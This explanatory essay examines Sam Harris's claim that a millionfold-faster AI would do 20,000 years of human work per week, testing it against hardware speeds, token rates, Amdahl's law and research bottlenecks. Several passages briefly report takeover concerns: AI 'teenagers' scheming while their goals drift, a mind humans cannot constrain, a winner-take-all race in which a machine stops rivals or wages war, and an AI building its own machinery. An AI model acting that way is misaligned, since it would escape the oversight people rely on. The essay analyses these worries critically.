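# Sam Harris's claim that a fast AI would do 20,000 years of human-level work per week

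## What Harris claimed and how he got 20,000 years

The claim that a fast AI would do 20,000 years of human-level work per week comes from Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist, philosopher and podcast host. He made it famous with a TED talk he gave in June 2016, which TED put online in September. Harris asked the audience to imagine an AI "no smarter than your average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT". He argued that because "electronic circuits function about a million times faster than biochemical ones", the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it. It would then do "20,000 years of human-level intellectual work" every week. He doubted that people could "even understand, much less constrain" such a mind.

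In his talk *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control Over It?*, Harris argued that machines far more capable than humans will come, and that people should worry about this now. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, lists the assumptions behind Harris's argument: intelligence is a product of information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence.

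Harris's speed argument supports his claim about the peak of intelligence. He had just placed a chicken, ordinary people and the mathematician John von Neumann on a line of rising intelligence, and had said that the line very probably extends far past von Neumann. For anyone who doubted this or couldn't picture such intelligence, Harris offered a route to superintelligence that needs no minds cleverer than the ones we know. Machines could exceed us, he said, "by virtue of speed alone". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already called this kind of machine a speed superintelligence. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines it as a system with the abilities of a typical human mind but a far higher speed. Harris could therefore describe his machine, in the same sentence, as superintelligent and no smarter than a university team.

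### Three versions

Harris had used the example about a year and a half before the talk, in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), a short essay for Edge, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers. The 2015 question was "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?", and nearly 200 people answered it that January, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Harris next tried the argument on the physicist David Deutsch, a guest on Harris's podcast, then called Waking Up and now Making Sense. Making Sense's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2015) is dated December 16, and a transcript, Waking Up's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), followed in August.

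| Version | Who thinks fast | Where the million comes from | What worries Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, January 2015 | A computer as intelligent as an average team at Stanford or MIT | The reader is to imagine it, "because it functions on a digital timescale" | The machine might not stay content to take direction |
| Waking Up, December 2015 | AI "teenagers" at the human level of intelligence | An "if", later put down to "clock speed" | Their goals could drift from ours very quickly |
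| TED, 2016 | An AI no smarter than such a team | Circuits are about a million times faster than biochemistry | People could neither understand the machine nor constrain it |

The teenagers were Deutsch's. He had compared the wish to shackle AIs with the age-old wish of parents to stop their children from having different ideas. Harris replied that if these teenagers think a million times faster than their parents, then each time the parents "let them scheme for a week", they will have schemed for 20,000 years. (Deutsch answered, among other things, that people could use the faster hardware too.)

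The status of the million-fold speedup changes between versions. In the essay, Harris asks the reader to imagine a machine that matches a research team and runs a million times faster, and then to consider what would follow. A critic can't refute this supposition, only doubt that it will ever come true, and the essay contains little to settle that doubt beyond the passing remark about a digital timescale. In the podcast, Harris again makes the speed conditional with an "if".

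In the talk, the audience has to imagine only the team, because Harris now derives the million from a fact about hardware. He argues that circuits are a million times faster than those in a brain, so the machine should think a million times faster. This is a better argument than the one in the essay because it gives people a reason to expect such a machine. But even if Harris is right about the circuits, the machine could think more slowly than he claims if it needs far more steps for a thought than a brain does.

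He has kept using the example. In The Diary Of A CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, an interview from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's current model, he imagined "10 smart guys in a room" who work, think and talk a million times faster than everyone else. The rest of us check in with them every two weeks, and in between they make 20,000 years of progress. Two weeks at a million times human speed is actually about 38,000 years, so he probably misremembered the interval.

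By 2025, people who share Harris's worry were using a smaller number. In the free part of Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), Harris talks to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his co-author Nate Soares. Harris does not mention his factor of a million there, but Soares talks about intelligence that "goes 10,000 times as fast". The same factor appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for the pair's book, If Anyone Builds It, where it is based on allowing a thousand transistor operations for each firing of a neuron. At 10,000 times human speed, a machine would do 192 years of thinking in a week and need almost two years to reach Harris's 20,000.

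### The arithmetic

Harris's figure comes from a single multiplication. In one calendar week, a mind that runs a million times faster than a person goes through a million weeks of subjective time, which is time measured by how much thinking the mind does. A million weeks is about 19,165 years, which Harris rounds up to 20,000.

His other figure comes from the same calculation. In the talk he describes a race between companies or countries to build the first such machine, and says that a six-month lead amounts to a lead of 500,000 years, "at a minimum". (The essay also describes the race but does not give this number.) Half a year times a million is 500,000 years. This is the gap when the runner-up switches on a machine of the same speed, and it does not widen after that, because each machine then adds a million subjective years per calendar year. Six months later the leader has done twice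 as much thinking as the runner-up, and after ten years only about 5 percent more. The lead is decisive only if the leader uses it early, for example by making its own machine faster or stopping the rival's. Harris plainly has something like this in mind, since he calls the race "a winner-take-all scenario" and says that the machine could wage war.

Harris's figure is too low in one respect, because a person who spends 20,000 years on research also sleeps, eats and takes weekends off, while the machine works continuously. A week has 168 hours, so at a million times human speed the machine thinks for 168 million subjective hours. That is 84,000 working years for a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year.

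Harris compares the machine to a team but never says whether the 20,000 years are the work of one person or of the whole group. The natural reading is that each member of the team works for the full 20,000 years. On that reading, the ten people in his later version would do about 190,000 person-years of work in a week, counted in calendar years, or 840,000 counted in working years.

These amounts of work are within human experience. UNESCO counted close to nine million full-time researchers worldwide for 2018. Together they do nine million person-years of work a year, or about 172,000 a week. The machine's week therefore equals a little over one week of the world's research on the calendar count and almost five weeks on the working count. If Harris meant 20,000 years of a single researcher's work, the world's researchers would do that much in less than a day. On the most generous of these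 counts, adding one such machine to all the human researchers would multiply the world's research effort by about six. That change would be enormous but understandable, like having more laboratories' worth of people working on more problems at once.

The order in which the work happens has no precedent. Nine million people working for a week can't build on a result that a colleague will reach next year, and a line of thought that needs forty steps, each depending on the one before, takes them about as long as it would take a small group. Harris's team could follow one line of thought for the equivalent of 20,000 years in a single week. That is about four times as long as people have been writing things down, or 500 consecutive careers of forty years, without anyone retiring or having to train a successor.

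Besides speed superintelligence, Bostrom describes two other forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarizes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that can be split up and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, however long they have. The world's researchers are a step toward the collective kind. Harris's machine has speed and, because it is a team, a small element of collective superintelligence, but he deliberately leaves out quality.

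The guide also contains an argument that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it can take the parts of a task one after another and loses less to communication. One exception seems important here. People in a group often know different things and approach a problem differently, and ten people have much less of that variety than nine million. According to the guide, a single fast system might vary its approach over time, but Harris's average team would have to develop those approaches along the way. The totals above therefore make the machine and the world's researchers look more interchangeable than they would be, since the machine would lose less to communication but start with less variety.

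### Where the idea came from

The idea of a millionfold speedup predates Harris. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, wrote about automated engineering systems that would work around a million times faster than human engineers.

Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, also combines a millionfold speed-up with a week. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has worked out how proteins fold, has laboratories make molecules to its design, and uses these to build its own machinery. He guesses that the turnaround would be about a week, but adds that he might think of a better way if he had 19,500 years of subjective time, his figure for a week at that speed. The numbers are nearly the same as Harris's, but Yudkowsky's week is the time the AI has to wait for couriers and chemistry. Harris treats the week as working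 time and leaves out these delays. He may well have had the chapter or something like it in mind, since he told Yudkowsky in 2025 that Yudkowsky had been "among the first people to make me concerned about AI".

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses a related but more dramatic idea, the speed explosion. He takes his short statement of it from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, though the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had made the argument in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that human-level AIs take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes a year, the one after that six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Twenty doublings would make the AIs about a million times faster, which is the speed of Harris's machine, and on these assumptions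 they would reach it with about two minutes of the four years left.

In Harris's speed argument, the machine runs at one constant speed and does not have to get any smarter, although he says elsewhere in the talk that he expects machines to improve themselves. Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, and says either could happen without the other. In a later reply to critics, he recalled that he had first seen the two ideas combined in 1997, on Yudkowsky's website.

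The closest earlier claim is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, a few months before the Edge essay. Harris knew Bostrom's work by the time he spoke to Deutsch, because he borrowed Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the world into paper clips. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's passage on speed, which describes a whole brain emulation, a copy of a human brain that runs as software. Bostrom writes that at 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

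Bostrom's and Harris's figures are consistent but cover different lengths of time. Bostrom counts an eight-hour working day, which at a million times human speed comes to a little over 900 years of work, or roughly a millennium. Harris counts seven days of running day and night at the same speed, which comes to 19,165 years, or roughly 20,000.

Bostrom also writes that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would watch a friend's dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. At Harris's speed, a half-second fall would seem to last almost six days.

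An emulation is a copy of a human mind, so it should be able to do what people do, and its speed-up factor is how fast it runs compared with the original. Harris talks about AI in general, which need not resemble a brain, so he needs some other basis for assuming both its ability and its speed.

### The argument as premises

Laid out in full, the argument of the TED talk has four premises.

1. People can build a machine that matches an average team of researchers. Harris presents this as the modest part, because it requires no ability that human groups lack.
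2. The machine would think about a million times faster than the team, because its circuits are about a million times faster than the biochemistry of a brain.
3. Its work would grow in proportion to its speed. Harris never states this premise. He says that the machine would "think" a million times faster, then that it would "perform" 20,000 years of work, and then he speaks of "progress", as if the three were the same quantity.
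4. People could not understand or constrain a mind that made progress at such a rate. Harris puts this as a question and leaves the audience to supply the answer.

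## Whether faster circuits would mean faster thinking

In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that anyone could ever build the machine in Harris's first premise. They hold that no computer will ever have even the intelligence of a crow or a rabbit.

They argue that a computer can run only algorithms, which are mathematical, so anyone who wants to put intelligence into a computer needs a mathematical model of whatever produces it. But brains are complex systems. Their parts change and combine in new ways, their behaviour depends on surroundings that nobody can fix in advance, and nobody can measure their starting state precisely enough to predict what they will do next. People can model the regular patterns in such a system, like the cycle of sleep and waking, but not the whole system.

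Landgrebe and Smith explain the success of machine translation by saying that engineers have found an algorithm that comes close enough to some of the outputs of human language, without modelling the people who speak it. Harris's claim requires no more than this, because his machine has to turn out the work of a research team, whether or not it models the researchers' brains. By late 2026, AI was producing such work in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and helped to solve long-open problems. Anthropic's Claude, guided by one mathematician, had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Nobody had found a proof in 167 years, so this one was not a regularly repeating pattern in human behaviour.

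These results don't touch their definition of intelligence, which they take from the philosopher Max Scheler. On this definition an intelligent act comes suddenly, serves the goals of whoever performs it, is new to them, and owes nothing to training or to trial and error. Training is how engineers make an AI model, so Landgrebe and Smith can go on denying that it is intelligent whatever it proves. (They would have trouble resting the denial on a failure to adapt, since GPT‑6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions.)

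The mathematics also leaves open whether anyone can model a whole brain and whether a machine could develop a will of its own. If nobody can model a brain, Bostrom's emulations will never run, but Harris's machine doesn't have to be an emulation. A will of its own would affect what the machine might do to people, not how much work it could do. A team at Stanford or MIT also does more than mathematics, so the first premise has better support for some kinds of research than for others.

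### Where the million comes from

A modern chip's clock runs at about a billion cycles per second. Neurons typically fire between one and a hundred times a second, and the fastest fire several hundred times. The chip's rate is ten million times that of a neuron firing a hundred times a second, and would be a million times that of one firing a thousand times a second. Harris's figure implies a speedup of about a million, which as a comparison of hardware is if anything a little low.

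But neither a cycle nor a firing is a thought. Getting from hardware to thinking takes another ratio:

speed-up factor = (cycles per second ÷ firings per second) × (firings per thought ÷ cycles per thought)

Only firings and cycles that must happen one after another count toward the time a thought takes, because steps that happen side by side add no time. Suppose a thought takes a hundred firings in a row in a brain, at a hundred firings a second. If a chip running at a billion cycles a second needs a hundred cycles for the same thought, it is ten million times faster than the brain. If it needs a billion cycles, the two are equally fast. Nobody knows how many firings in a row a thought takes.

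*It's not Intelligence*, a Conscious Entities blog post about the TED talk, contains this objection without the algebra. The blogger writes that assuming human-style thinking speeds up along with computation "just begs the question", and points out that people who have used word processors and spreadsheets for twenty years still wait for them, although the machines have become incomparably more powerful. The blogger also guesses that neurons might already be close to some natural optimum. The charge of begging the question is fair, since Harris goes from circuits to thought without an argument. Word processors still keep people waiting partly because their makers used much of the extra speed to run bigger programs.

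### Counting the steps

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a January 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Ege Erdil counted the steps that language models of the time took. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can't start on the next token until it has the previous one. For each token, the chip has to multiply large matrices (tables of numbers) many times in a row.

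Erdil's example is the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Reaching the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and reaching the next nearest takes 200 or more. The smallest possible matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model had about 100 layers with at least two of these multiplications in each, and every multiplication needed the result of the one before. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds per token, or about 28 million cycles, so the model could write about 50 tokens per second.

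A commenter on the post estimated that 50 tokens per second is about 20 words per second, while a person typing quickly writes one. That would make the speed-up factor 20, so Harris's machine would do 20 weeks of work in a week.

Typing speed is a poor measure of thinking speed. People can think faster than they type, but no researcher produces good science at a word per second all day. A proper test would compare how long the machine and the team take to do the same piece of research. Comparing the machine with a typist still gives an idea of the scale, because even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the factor is 2,000, far below a million.

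Erdil went further and denied that the models of 2024 thought faster than people in any meaningful sense. He estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second and that a model needed between 10^11 and 10^12 for each token, so a brain has the capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But that capacity comes from billions of slow neurons working at once. Even if they needed only one round of firing for each of the 200 successive multiplications, a token would take them two seconds at a hundred rounds per second. Erdil's comparison concerns the amount of work a brain does, so Harris could accept it and still be right that a machine gets through a sequence of steps faster.

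The argument resumed in 2025 over Yudkowsky and Soares's allowance of a thousand transistor operations per neuron firing in If Anyone Builds It. Critics objected that a firing does far more computing than that. Defenders replied that the thousand refers to operations in a row, and that a chip can do any number of others at the same time. This defence is reasonable for chips that somebody could build, but the allowance was much too small for the chips people were using. A brain has time for about a hundred firings in a row in the second it takes to type a word, while an A100 needed about 70 million cycles per word, or about 700,000 for each of those firings.

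### Speeds in 2026

Erdil was describing the hardware of early 2024, but the figure of 50 tokens per second was still about right in 2026. In August of that year OpenAI began to offer GPT‑5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, which is up to 14 times the standard speed according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), so the standard speed is about 54. Chips had improved, but OpenAI was using them to run a far more capable model, and its standard-speed customers waited about as long for each word as before.

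Claude Fable 5.2 is somewhat faster. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of independent test results, lists it as first for intelligence in November 2026, with a speed of 103 tokens per second. Customers can pay double for a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

OpenAI's 750 tokens per second depend on chips from Cerebras. Cerebras (2026) explains that on a GPU, the usual chip for AI, the numbers that make up the model are stored in separate memory and have to be sent to the processor again for every token. Cerebras makes each of its chips from an entire silicon wafer, which leaves room to store those numbers beside the circuits that use them. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports that another large model, Kimi K2.6, runs at close to 1,000 tokens per second on the same kind of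 hardware. Cerebras says its newest system can produce more than 1,000 tokens per second on models fifty times as large.

A much smaller model has run much faster. The Toronto startup Taalas built a chip with one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wired permanently into its transistors. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, gives its speed as 17,000 tokens per second for each user. An outside tester got similar results, mostly between 15,000 and 16,000, in CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026), but warned that the answers are not always correct. With eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the model is far less capable than a research team, and Bajic concedes that squeezing it onto the chip reduced its quality somewhat.

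At the commenter's rate of two and a half tokens per word, these speeds convert as follows.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Times faster than a typist | Work done in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large model on GPUs, 2024 | 50 | 20 | 20 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2, normal service | 103 | 41 | 41 weeks |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | up to 750 | 300 | almost 6 years |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | about 1,000 | 400 | almost 8 years |
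| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 6,800 | 130 years |
| Harris's machine | 2.5 million | 1,000,000 | 19,165 years |

The table probably makes the machines look faster than they are, because much of what a model writes is reasoning that nobody reads. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, took almost four minutes to begin an answer, long enough to generate about 24,000 tokens. Faster chips also speed up whole tasks less than they speed up token generation. By Cerebras' own figures, GPT‑5.6 Sol generated tokens 14 times faster on Cerebras' chips, but finished a sample of professional work only 5.6 times faster and a sample of exam questions only 6.9 times faster. Part of a task's time is spent on steps such as running a program and waiting for the result, which a faster model doesn't shorten.

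### A circuit for every connection

None of these speeds is a physical limit. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern starts from a task that a Cerebras system finished in 1.5 seconds. He lists ways to cut the time, such as shorter reasoning, fewer layers, wiring the model into the chip, and a faster clock with more aggressive cooling. He would not be surprised if all of them combined brought it down to 10 milliseconds. The Cerebras system wrote 1,500 tokens per second, so this 150-fold speedup would make it about 90,000 times as fast as the typist.

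In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that a machine could run a million times faster than the brain. A brain has separate wiring for each connection, whereas a GPU reuses a limited number of multiplying circuits. The engineer proposed a machine with a multiplying circuit for each connection, so that a whole layer could do its multiplications in a single cycle. Nvidia's H100 chip has about 564,000 suitable circuits, so a machine built this way for GPT‑3.5, which the engineer assumed to have 175 billion connections, would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. If the brain takes 1,000 to 2,000 steps per second and the machine runs at the H100's clock speed of 1.755 billion cycles per second, the machine would be about one to two million times faster.

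That calculation allows one clock cycle per layer. The engineer later allowed ten and found that a millionfold speed-up would then require a clock speed of 6 to 10 billion cycles per second. At the H100's actual clock speed, the same reasoning gives a speed-up of 175,000 to 280,000 times.

Another commenter objected that signals would take too long to cross so much silicon. A network with 10^15 connections, roughly as many as a brain has, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so if every clock cycle had to wait for a signal to cross, the clock could run at only about 300,000 cycles a second, or 300 times as fast as the brain. The engineer replied that nobody would build the network as a single chip. Thousands of chips, with a group for each layer, would each run on its own fast clock and pass results along by optical links.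 The objector answered that the delay between chips still adds to the time for each token.

The time signals spend travelling depends on the size of the network. Suppose the silicon lies flat, each of 100 layers fills its own square, and a signal has to cross every square once. For 175 billion connections, the squares are less than two metres wide and all the crossings take about 0.6 microseconds, which permits 1.7 million tokens per second. For the brain-sized network, the squares are more than 130 metres wide and the crossings take 44 microseconds, which permits about 22,000 tokens per second, or 9,000 times the typist's speed. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances if the builders could remove the heat.

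The engineer didn't expect anyone to build this machine soon, because the same silicon earns far more when many slower jobs share it. The Taalas chip is the closest so far, but it runs at about 1/150 of Harris's speed, with a model less than a twentieth the size of the engineer's example. In August 2026, the chip designer AMD agreed to buy Taalas. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) gives a target of about 20 billion parameters for the next chip's model. Each chip can run only the model it was built for, and Taalas needs about two months to design a chip for a new model.

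### One fast mind or many copies

Harris's 20,000 years are a total, so a company could reach it without a very fast machine by running many copies of a slower one. On the typist's scale, one copy of Claude Fable 5.2 does 41 weeks of work in a week, so about 24,000 copies would do a million weeks of work, or roughly 20,000 years. Erdil thinks throughput, the total amount of work done in a given time, is a more sensible measure of AI than clock speed. By the post's estimate, all the people in the world do the equivalent of 8 × 10^24 operations per second, as much as eight billion H100s.

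Throughput and serial speed, the speed at which a system completes steps that depend on one another, compete for the same hardware. A chip can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has stressed this as the basic trade-off in running AI models. Buying more GPUs raises throughput but does not automatically speed up a single answer. If engineers split a model across several chips, the chips must wait for one another after every layer, and Cerebras notes that beyond a certain point each extra chip makes the model slower.

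Copies are very useful when a job can be split into parts that can be done at the same time, and teams of AI agents have already written large formal proofs this way. But copies don't speed up research in which every step depends on the result of the last. If such research would take one person forty years, a machine working at 41 times human speed would need almost a year, and so would 24,000 copies of it. At GPT‑5.6 Sol's fastest speed it would take seven weeks, and Harris's machine would finish in 21 minutes.

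The copies could save some of that year by guessing. While one worked on a step, others could start the next step from each of its likely results, then discard the work based on wrong guesses. Gwern suggests the same trick for a model that is waiting for a user to reply. It works when there are only a few likely results, which is much less common in research than in conversation.

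## Whether more thinking time would yield as much progress

Even if Harris's machine were built and did 20,000 years of thinking in a week, he would be right to call those years "progress" only if researchers spent all their time thinking.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, calls the belief that more thinking time would yield as much progress "thinkism". In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he names Harris among the people who take a superhuman AI seriously, and says nobody can solve cancer or ageing by thought alone. Reading every paper in print won't tell anyone how a cell ages. Researchers have to run experiments, then run more when the data are contradictory. A cell's metabolism is slow and can't be sped up, so results take days, months or years. Kelly says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing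 new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly does expect AI to speed up discovery significantly. What he denies is that the discoveries would come at once.

Learning might take calendar time too. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued this in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk given four months after Harris's. He was answering Bostrom, but he attacked a premise that Harris shares, that an AI would run on the time scale of electronics. Cegłowski had needed years of growing up, school and university before he could give his talk, and he said an AI would also have to learn from a world where things take seconds or longer to happen, and from people, who talk at their own pace. He thought people might have to babysit it for decades.

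That turned out to be wrong about the AI that people later built. Language models learn mostly from text that already exists, so developers can train one in months, and a copy needs no childhood. But text contains only what people have already found out. Cegłowski's other argument, that much of what we call intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation, has held up better. He said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could start making microchips again.

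Conscious Entities makes the related point that inventions often have to wait for other advances. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine, but nobody in his time could make a strong enough boiler. People had the basic idea of television as soon as they had film and the telegraph, but nobody could build one until after several separate advances. Harris's team might think of all the necessary advances in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to smelt the metal, test the boiler and start again if it burst.

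The same blogger mentions Darwin and Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection after studying tropical species and reading Malthus. Darwin's dates give an idea of what faster thinking could have saved. He set out on the Beagle in 1831, got back in 1836, read Malthus in 1838 and first published the theory in 1858. If everything after the voyage had been thinking, a Darwin who thought a million times faster would have finished in about five years instead of 27. (He actually spent much of that time on barnacles, pigeons and letters, so the saving would have been smaller.)

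### A faster Einstein

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker have argued about a smaller speed-up. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) imagined an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. If it started with the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later.

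Pinker answered that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a constant speed-up hardly helps. There are 2^*n* possible theories that take *n* binary digits to write down. In the time a slow machine needs to check all theories of one length, a machine a thousand times faster can check all theories ten digits longer, and Harris's machine can check all theories twenty digits longer.

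Aaronson replied that he had started with an AI as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through all those theories, then sped it up. He is right, and Harris could give the same reply, since researchers at Stanford don't try out theories at random.

A comment by Ernest Davis, another computer scientist, poses a bigger problem for Harris. Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution. He expected this to produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. He accepted that a fast Einstein would have produced the famous papers within a week or so, but doubted that anyone could know how much more would follow. Aaronson considered it radical to claim that Einstein would achieve little more in a thousand years at his peak. Harris's average team would have to keep having good ideas for 20,000 years, twenty times as long, with nobody new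 joining. No group of people has ever tried this, so the premise is uncertain even for research that requires only thought.

Pinker also made Kelly's point that data arrive "at a rate set by the world". He concluded, "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." Aaronson had already conceded that his Einstein could propose experiments to human physicists but would have an excruciating wait for the answers. At Harris's speed, an experiment that takes a day would seem to take 2,700 years.

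Mateus Araújo, another commenter, pointed out that physics would have moved much faster even so. By his reckoning, the theories behind special relativity were in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have developed it 43 years before Einstein did. This is a good answer to Kelly's claim about colliders, because old data can contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. But nobody produced the electromagnetic waves that Maxwell's theory predicted until Heinrich Hertz did in the late 1880s. Before then, a fast thinker would have been building on a theory that might have been false.

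### The share of the work that is thinking

How much these delays matter depends on how much of the work they take up. Call the share of a project's original time that goes on thinking *p*. The rest, 1 − *p*, goes on everything else, such as growing cells, building equipment and waiting for deliveries. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, its share of the time shrinks to *p*/*s*, while the rest takes as long as before. So:

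overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was interested in how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it must run in sequence. The bottleneck sets a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. With *s* at Harris's million, it gives these results:

| Share of time spent thinking | Overall speed-up | Work done in one week |
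|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 weeks |
| 90% | 10 | 10 weeks |
| 99% | 100 | almost 2 years |
| 99.9% | 999 | 19 years |
| 99.9999% | 500,000 | about 9,600 years |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 19,165 years |

The AI could reach even half of Harris's figure only if no more than a millionth of the work was something other than thinking. In a forty-year career of 2,000 hours a year, a millionth is less than five minutes.

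Even when thinking takes up 90 percent of the time, most of the millionfold speed is wasted. A machine only a hundred times faster than people would speed up the work 9.2 times overall, compared with 10 times for Harris's.

The natural reply is that *p* isn't fixed. Someone with thousands of years to plan can choose the one experiment that settles the question and skip nine others that wouldn't. A fast team could also run many experiments at once, get more out of old data, or design quicker instruments. Suppose this cuts the time for everything besides thinking by a factor of *k*. The ceiling on the team's speedup then rises to *k*/(1 − *p*), so a team that spent 90 percent of its time thinking and now needs a tenth of the laboratory time can go up to 100 times faster instead of 10. To reach the full millionfold speedup, it would also have to cut the laboratory time by a factor of a million.

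Simulation is the most promising way to make such a cut, since it turns laboratory work into computing. Kelly accepts that simulations can narrow down the options. But he argues that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that people have to check in real time, against reality, whether the omission matters. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. Kelly's objection seems right for a new drug, where the question is often what it does to people over several years. It matters much less in a field where scientists already know the relevant laws well enough to trust a simplified model.

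### Forecasts from people who expect fast AI

People who expect AI to transform science within years mostly assume far lower speeds than Harris does, and they expect progress to speed up by even less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI might work at 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies. He listed what would hold it back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems that are inherently too complex to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He expected AI to find ways around some of these over time. In biology, he predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the same range of speeds.

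*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, covers AI research, which needs no cell cultures. Harris discussed it with Kokotajlo on his podcast, in *Countdown to Superintelligence* (2025). At one stage of the scenario, a company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster than a person, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast. Six months later it has 300,000 copies of a better researcher, each thinking 50 times faster than a person, and together they make about a year of progress per week. Harris's machine is supposed to do 20,000 years of work in the same time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues attribute the gap between work and progress mainly to the limited computing power for experiments.

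Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to find out what such a speed-up would be like. They spent two hours role-playing their own work with imaginary AIs that could handle tasks that would take a person about 200 hours (METR, 2026). In the game, agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work overnight. The researchers then spent the day checking the work or trying to understand the results, and their research went roughly three times as fast as usual. That figure is a guess, but in the role-play, progress was also limited by people's need to read what the machines produced, a bottleneck that Kelly leaves out.

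### What limits AI research

Training a model to test an idea takes chips and time, so AI research depends on computing power roughly as biology depends on laboratories. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their basic model, labour could replace computing power quite easily. But when they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the best models, extra researchers were of little use without extra chips.

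Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued the same year that limits on computing power probably wouldn't stop a rapid acceleration in its early stages, though they could later. One of his reasons is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. In that case, the research itself would raise *k*.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that this probably makes each researcher more than twice as productive. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, a standard economic model puts the productivity gain at the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. The true figure could be lower, because AI tends to write longer code than people do and some of it is barely useful. Faster researchers also still have to share the same chips. Ryan Greenblatt, who works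 on AI safety, has suggested that when computing power stays the same, progress grows roughly with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed. By that rule, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

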